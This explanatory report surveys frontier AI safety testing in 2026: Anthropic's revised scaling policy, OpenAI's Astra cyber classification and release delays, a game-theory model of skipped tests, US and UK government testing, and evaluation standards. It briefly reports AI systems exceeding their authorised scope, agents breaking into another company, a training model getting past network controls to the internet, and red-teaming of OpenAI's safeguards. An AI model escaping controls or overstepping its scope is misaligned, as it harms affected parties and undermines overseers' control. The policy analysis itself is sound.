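Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that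 its models add little to the danger its rivals already create.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review. A worrying result in biology would not by itself trigger the requirement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, specified evaluations every three months, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold buffer of further scaling between the model under test and a dangerous one. A year later the company reviewed its own compliance, in notes that Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside the policy. It found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one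 domain to establish the buffer.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements, because it thought that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Those are good reasons, but a failure to match "expected efforts of potential adversaries", part of what replaced the 1%, is harder to recognise as a breach than a three-day delay.

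The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the company's main promise not to deploy a model until the required safeguards were in place, unless the model was far enough below the thresholds.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose model could help novices build biological weapons make a strong argument that the model won't make them significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

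Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now asks instead for an argument that a system is safe.

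*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account that supplements Anthropic's announcement, anticipates disappointment at the retreat from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned the company might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The warning makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many readers had assumed.

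Critics object that Anthropic has given up the most important part of its safety framework. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, listed the new version among his reasons to doubt the company. He said that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biology requests. Thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts cautiously, but not that it would do so in a harder case, which the old promise was meant to cover.

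GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, and it welcomes the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals. It also notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. In October, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the goals early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The goal was for its automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as participants in its bug bounty programme could. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

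Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, it must match their overall level of risk reduction.

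Anthropic has no duty to delay in the most likely situation, where at least one close competitor has weak safeguards or Anthropic can't tell how strong that competitor's safeguards are. Neither promise applies to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover, and remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

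*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, which lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's. When it is unclear what rivals are doing, OpenAI's requirements still apply, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence about its rivals.

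### A threshold crossed on the eve of a share sale

The automated-research threshold soon became a practical concern. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it specified that a constant overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

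In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its documentation for Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

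That is a reasonable reading of the definition, which includes progress the company merely expects. But the requirement for an outside review depends on a model crossing the threshold, so a finding about the company as a whole does not clearly trigger it. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work under a separate agreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Thezvi disputes the later finding on Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close. The company's ability to redefine the threshold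 it applies matters a great deal in a case this close.

### OpenAI restricts one Astra and shelves the next

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations.

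According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

Before Astra's classification was final, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before deployment. Later in August, OpenAI disclosed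 a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and said its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements.

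On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would receive the model's full cyber capabilities.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's classification was cautious. In Irregular's outside assessment, Astra did not meet the definition because it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence from its own tests. Either way, it treated an uncertain result as a reason for safeguards. Thresholds ought to work this way, because a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

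The framework gave OpenAI little guidance on what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, describes the top of the earlier four-level scale as the point at which OpenAI should stop training a model. By the time a model reached the top level, OpenAI was prepared to release it with restrictions and was rewriting the framework. Nobody could have predicted restricted access from the label "Critical", though it may well have been the better policy, since defenders can also use such a model.

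The second decision went further, with OpenAI halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. No law required the tests or the delay, so this is a clear case of voluntary testing changing a release.

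It is less clear that the published framework led to the decision. OpenAI's framework tracks three dangers, and a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of them. The framework addresses that tendency indirectly, since a cyber classification also calls for safeguards against misalignment, as the 2025 critique notes. Recent accidents are a simpler explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September a model in training had got past network controls and reached the internet. After the second incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

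OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and says that its new requirements slow releases. The delay was limited, though. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) links to a report of 17 November that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after it shelved the previous version.

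### Why both developers may skip the test

A simple model shows why a developer might skip a test even if it believes everyone would be better off with testing. Two developers each choose whether to test. Testing delays a developer, which lowers its payoff by c. Each developer's testing benefits both by b, because an accident at either company could also harm the other. A developer that skips gains s from a rival that tests, for instance by taking its customers, and the rival loses the same amount. A developer that skips also faces an expected penalty of qF, where q is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine.

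If the rival tests, a developer gets 2b − c by testing and b + s − qF by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer gets b − c − s by testing and −qF by skipping. In both cases testing yields b + qF − c − s more than skipping, so it is the better choice when b + qF > c + s.

The table below shows the outcomes when c = 2, s = 3, b = 3 and there is no penalty. The first number in each cell is developer A's result and the second is developer B's.

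| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| A skips | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better by skipping testing, so both skip and get 0, though each would get 4 if both tested. This can happen without either developer being reckless. With these values of c and s, both skip for any b between 1 and 5, even though both would prefer that everyone tested.

An expected penalty above 2 changes the choice, so the fine has to exceed 8 if a regulator catches one skipped test in four, and 40 if it catches one in twenty. Inspections can therefore deter skipped tests as much as heavy fines can, and a large fine won't deter an offence that nobody can detect.

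Cheaper tests also help, but only if they reduce the rival's advantage, s. If s stayed at 3, a developer would be indifferent between testing and not testing even if testing were free. In practice, a quicker test gives the rival less time to take customers, so s should fall along with the cost of testing, c.

Promises that depend on a rival's behaviour can work without a fine. Suppose A will test if B tests, and will skip if it discovers in time that B is skipping. B gets 4 by testing. If it skips, it gets 0 when A finds out and 6 when A doesn't. B is then better off testing if A's chance of finding out is above one third. However, B also has to believe A's promise, and A could still get 6 by breaking it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a similar structure and depends on information in the same way. Public test results and outside evaluators who can report what they find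 would make such a promise more credible.

The model leaves out several things that favour testing. A reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, and a business that connects an AI model to its own systems may prefer a tested one, which lowers s. Liability works like a fine, though it usually applies only after harm has occurred and been traced to the developer. Fear of accidents may matter most. A developer suffers more than its rival when its own model breaks into another company, so testing brings it a private benefit on top of b. In the example, a private benefit above 2 would be enough to make a developer test without a regulator, and OpenAI may well have been in that position after the summer of 2026.

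On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safety and security. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

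A company can do this more easily when it has just raised $81 billion than when a rival is about to overtake it. Also, in the model a developer either tests or doesn't, while a real developer can run a superficial test and avoid the penalty and most of the delay. Amodei now wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which would place the same burden on Anthropic's rivals.

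## Government testing by agreement: CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the 2026 executive order

Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would build on voluntary testing that already exists. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested frontier models before release since 2024. Their staff have no stake in a model's sales, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company may lack. But the institutes depend on developers to hand over the models, and neither can stop a release.

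### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training the largest models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results to the US government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The provisional threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies only had to report this information, so a bad result did not block a release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

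Biden's government had also begun to test models itself. According to The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

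Testing continued after the reporting duty ended. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre continued to evaluate models, and the government renegotiated the existing agreements to suit its new priorities.

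Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026 with CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and staff from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which gives testers an advantage over most attackers.

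By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total includes tests done after release, and a single model may account for several evaluations. NIST's announcement did not list the models or the results, so readers can't tell from the figure what share of frontier models the government tested before release.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had already removed the announced details of the agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal was an early sign of how little the government would say about its testing from then on, though it doesn't mean that the agreements lapsed.

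### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

In May, Trump called off the signing of a new order on AI and cybersecurity at the last minute, after several technology executives reportedly objected to it. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The review window was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft and is 30 days in the final version, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

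Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to create the testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

They first had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold, so whether a model is covered depends on how good it is at hacking, whatever its size. This fits the danger better than a compute threshold would, but it means a developer can't work out for itself whether a model is covered. It has to ask the government, which it can do while the model is still in development.

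A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with defence, including access to covered models where appropriate.

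The 30-day window comes before the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. Suppose a company plans to share a model with several banks on 1 October and with the public on 1 November. Government testers could start on 1 September, leaving two months to deal with any problem before the public release. But because 30 days is a maximum, the company would also meet the terms if it offered access on 29 September, even if its own staff had already used the model for months.

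A month may be long enough for automated cyber tests, but not for anything like the wet-lab trial. The order doesn't call for such a trial, because it doesn't cover biological weapons. It also doesn't cover models that escape their developer's control, except where their cyber capabilities put them within its scope. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats.

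The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, then gives the NSA's director the final say over "such a determination", in consultation with other officials. That phrase could mean the threshold, the decision about an individual model, or both. IAPS, a policy institute, takes it to mean that several agencies contribute to the threshold and the director then decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both jobs. On either reading, an intelligence agency applies a secret test, and nobody outside the government can check the result.

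Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order has no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and it doesn't specify what should happen if a model proves alarmingly good at hacking. The testers can try to persuade the developer to strengthen its safeguards or to share the model with defenders first, but section 3 gives them no further power if the developer refuses.

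The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves open what resources the benchmarking will need.

### A finished framework that the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it. The order called for a classified process, which explains the secrecy about the tests but not why companies and the public can't read the rules for taking part.

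The framework was still unpublished in September, and no public version seems to have appeared since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one had taken place. A company can therefore skip the review without its customers or rivals finding out, which removes one of the few pressures that usually push companies to comply with a voluntary scheme.

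Sam Altman said around the time of GPT-6 Astra's release that OpenAI had submitted the model for review, and called the process "productive". He did not publicly say what the government had tested or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result. Constantin reports that Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, reviewed a draft of the framework, but this doesn't show that either submitted a model.

The little that is known about exclusions comes from unnamed sources. Semafor relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. That description doesn't mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Exempting cheap software would probably exclude many of them, and limiting the vetting to US developers would exclude every Chinese one. If so, the government would review models that a company can still restrict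 after release, but not many of those that nobody can recall. The report may be wrong or out of date, and outsiders can't check it against the text.

### CAISI stops publishing

The order gives NIST a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. Some officials thought it assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The centre was expected to continue evaluating models for use inside the government.

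One objection came from Ted Budd, a senator in the president's own Republican Party. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's involvement but argues that open findings help American researchers and benchmark developers. He also points out that CAISI's published research on security vulnerabilities in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Even people who care mainly about competition with China therefore have a reason to want the results published.

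CAISI also had unstable leadership and a small budget. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Five studies like the 2025 wet-lab trial would use almost all of it.

After Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could suppress or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the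 centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had altered a finding.

The centre now says little publicly, but on 16 October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guidance's ten voluntary practices. Under these practices, companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in company controls frequently, and should assess the risks before starting a training run or an evaluation. The advice is sensible after the summer's break-ins, but it covers how to run tests safely and doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for.

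CAISSI also helps develop new benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and released on 28 October. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but it found no such pattern.

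Like the virology scores, these figures don't show what a novice could do in a laboratory. Their publication shows that a company working with the centre can release results about a sensitive subject, but the public no longer gets the centre's findings on individual frontier models.

### How the British institute differs

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model either. It began in November 2023 and says it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. That figure can't be compared directly with CAISI's 40 evaluations, since an institute may evaluate the same model several times. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to oversee.

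It also publishes results for named models. Its reports on the simulated network attack gave readers enough detail to judge how far to trust the result, which nobody outside the government can do with the NSA's benchmark. The published scores still give an attacker little help in repeating what the model did.

The best-documented case of British testing changing a product involved safeguards rather than capabilities. According to OpenAI, UK AISI began trying to bypass its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model that did not refuse requests, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. The testers reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by repairing parts of the system, retraining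 some classifiers and changing how it enforced its policies. This work began before ChatGPT Agent's release in July and continued afterwards.

Without that access, an outsider would probably have found fewer of the weaknesses, or found them after criminals had. But OpenAI chose what to provide and which problems to fix, and most of what the public knows about the episode comes from the company. The British arrangement makes more information about capabilities public than the American one does, but it is no more binding.

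### Voluntary on paper

The administration has shown that it can act against a model without a licensing law. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that in June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models, citing what the company called unspecified national security concerns. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may want to consider this action alongside the executive order, including how it affects companies' willingness to comply.

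This is the best evidence that the scheme is compulsory in practice for the largest developers. A company that has watched a rival lose its main product has a good reason to show its next model to the government before release. Suppose taking part would delay a release by a month, costing the developer $100 million, and a forced withdrawal would cost $2 billion. Taking part would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a withdrawal by more than five percentage points. In the earlier model of two competing developers, the threat of withdrawal works like a fine of unknown size and likelihood.

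The argument depends on participation making a withdrawal less likely, but the order offers no protection to a developer that submits a model and follows the testers' advice. Submission could alert officials to a capability they had not noticed and lead them to intervene. A cautious company might still rather talk to officials early than be surprised later, but one that distrusted the administration could reasonably decline to participate.

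Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that the lack of transparency and due process makes it easier for the administration to intervene against companies. A published threshold would limit officials as well as developers, since a company below it could object to being singled out. If the threshold is secret, a company can't tell whether officials are applying the same rule to everyone.

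Lawyers at the firm Skadden give clients another reason to take the order seriously: the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The agencies are gaining experience with access agreements and secure testing, which a mandatory scheme would also need. But Congress would have to write that scheme into law with hardly any public evidence of how the voluntary one had worked.

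So far, the scheme puts real pressure on a few American companies but hasn't made testing routine. Developers that are small, foreign or indifferent to the White House's opinion can ignore it, and even OpenAI could stop taking part without telling the public.

### The case for and against secret criteria

The White House has offered little public defence of the secrecy and did not answer CBS News's repeated requests for comment. The order itself offers a partial justification, since it treats advanced cyber capability as a national security matter and promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Companies would be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if its details might become public.

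A columnist at Semafor thinks the framework's main value is strategic, because it gives the government early knowledge of coming capabilities, which could help with both attack and defence. A government that plans to use a capability, or to repair its own systems before others learn of a weakness, has good reason to keep quiet. He adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government probably has no proven method to hide. If he is right, the secrecy is less sinister than critics fear, but there is also less reason to trust the review.

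Some secrecy also helps keep test scores meaningful. If questions are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and their models then score well without being more capable in general. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason, and Scale has kept the DualChem data private.

Critics reply that the government judges other dangerous products far more openly. Tech Policy Press compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets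 the law on these issues.

Developers also have reason to complain, because a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan its release dates or safeguards around it. Officials can also move the threshold without telling anyone. When Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold, outsiders could at least compare the old and new text.

Much of this dispute comes from treating the scheme as a single secret. The government has strong reasons to hide the test questions, because publishing them would spoil the test and might help attackers. It can also reasonably withhold details of a vulnerability until the affected companies have fixed it. It has much weaker reasons to hide everything else. It could publish the rules for taking part, the kinds of capability it tests, the number of attempts and the names of the models it has reviewed. OpenAI publicly announced that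 Astra had reached the company's own Critical level, and UK AISI regularly reports which models are best at attacking networks. These disclosures weaken the objection that naming a model that crossed the threshold would tell thieves what to steal.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two fixes that would keep the voluntary scheme and the classified tests. Its main concern is that the same agency sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert could notice a mistake.

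It would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit organisations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities, staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work similarly in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services.

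Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the partners that get early access to a covered model. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. The order has no published criteria, so a hospital or a bank can't tell whether it qualifies. Publishing them would also make it harder for officials or developers to favour their friends.

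Both ideas are practical and would cost little compared with a new regulator. The assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds several of these centres. They might still catch a badly designed test, because they would not have designed it and their reputation depends on technical work. The public would learn more about who gets early access but hardly anything more about how the government tests the models. A developer could still avoid the review without anyone outside the government knowing.

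## Technical standards for how evaluations are run

An outside assessor can catch a badly designed test more easily when evaluators have already agreed on what a good one looks like. Technical standards are supposed to record that agreement. So far, most of the documents that apply to frontier AI describe how to organise testing, and few specify tests that must be run on a model.

### From a shared method to a legal requirement

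A practice usually becomes a standard in stages. Evaluators settle on a shared method, and an industry group or a network of government institutes writes it down. A formal standards body may then circulate drafts, collect comments and vote. Nobody has to follow the resulting standard until a law or contract refers to it. A practice can also skip stages, as when a company writes its own testing rules into a supplier's contract.

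Separating practice tasks from scored tasks is about halfway to becoming standard practice. Evaluators try many prompts and settings during elicitation, and some of these will do well on a particular set of tasks by luck. If evaluators then report the best score on the same tasks, they overstate what the model can do. UK AISI has a protocol for avoiding this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, now recommends the same approach. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to explore with two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the full set, and leave the rest untouched until the final run.

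In a benchmark of 100 tasks, that leaves about 25 for the final score. If the model solves half of them, the 95% uncertainty range extends about 20 percentage points either way, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.2. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark can hold back more tasks. But evaluators can't split a test that consists of one long simulated attack, such as UK AISI's 32-step network attack, so they would have to tune their prompts on a different computer network.

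### What the existing documents specify

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose mandate includes supporting the development of standards. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its July 2024 brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, described the measurement of AI safety as still relatively immature. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defined three kinds of assessment.

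- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one that the developer judged safe enough to release.
- A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model supplies a skill whose absence would otherwise stop an attacker, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation assessment has people work through a large part of an attack, with and without the model. The 2025 wet-lab trial was a test of this kind.

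A developer can start with the comparison, which takes fewer resources, and move on to the simulation only if the earlier assessments can't rule out the danger. This gives companies a common vocabulary and a sensible process but doesn't require any particular test. The Forum accepts any method that "rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions". Relative assessments can also miss gradual increases when developers repeat them. If each release may score two points higher than the last and still count as similar, ten releases can add twenty points without any of them failing the comparison. A standard could prevent this by fixing the model that developers compare against.

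NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI, which was still publishing then, based it on its experience of testing frontier models with American developers. The guide covers how to define an objective, choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and includes a glossary. It is voluntary and specifies only a process, so an evaluator could follow all of it without testing for dangerous capabilities. A companion publication, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics. NIST also runs some tests itself, on data that developers haven't seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins with models that interpret images and text.

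The international network built its own document on the NIST draft and added more detail on elicitation. The document also helps evaluators handle the conflict between comparing models and finding each one's limit. The network advises evaluators to always score answers by the same rules, but says they may vary the prompts and settings when they want to know the best a model can do. It also advises them to run several trials, report the uncertainty, and keep full logs with the model version and settings.

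This guidance is useful for routine testing, but the network limited it to automated tests that already exist. It excludes red-teaming, uplift trials, the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, although the network thinks much of its advice also applies to agent tests. The guidance therefore omits or only partly covers the tests that come closest to severe harm, including the simulated network attack and the wet-lab trial.

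ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal international standard, and companies can be certified as meeting it. It covers an organisation's management system for AI: its policies, who is responsible for what, how it assesses risk and how it reviews whether these work. The certifier examines that system and doesn't test what a model can do. The standard sets no dangerous-capability test, so a company could be certified without checking whether its model helps with biological weapons.

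The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the EU formally cites one of them, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But the drafts mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and mostly specify processes for matters like risk management, data quality and accuracy. Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, which has its own code of practice.

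China already has a formal standard that specifies tests and supports a legal duty, though the tests mainly concern matters such as forbidden content, discrimination and users' rights rather than dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules from August 2023 require a security assessment before the release of public-facing generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, gives concrete criteria for these assessments, including numerical thresholds, and covers 31 categories of risk.

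China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The national standards committee TC260 and the country's computer emergency team wrote the framework, which is non-binding. It provides a vocabulary for classifying risks and sets out high-level measures against them. TC260's separate emergency guidelines specify a process for responding to incidents, which they sort into ten categories and four levels of severity.

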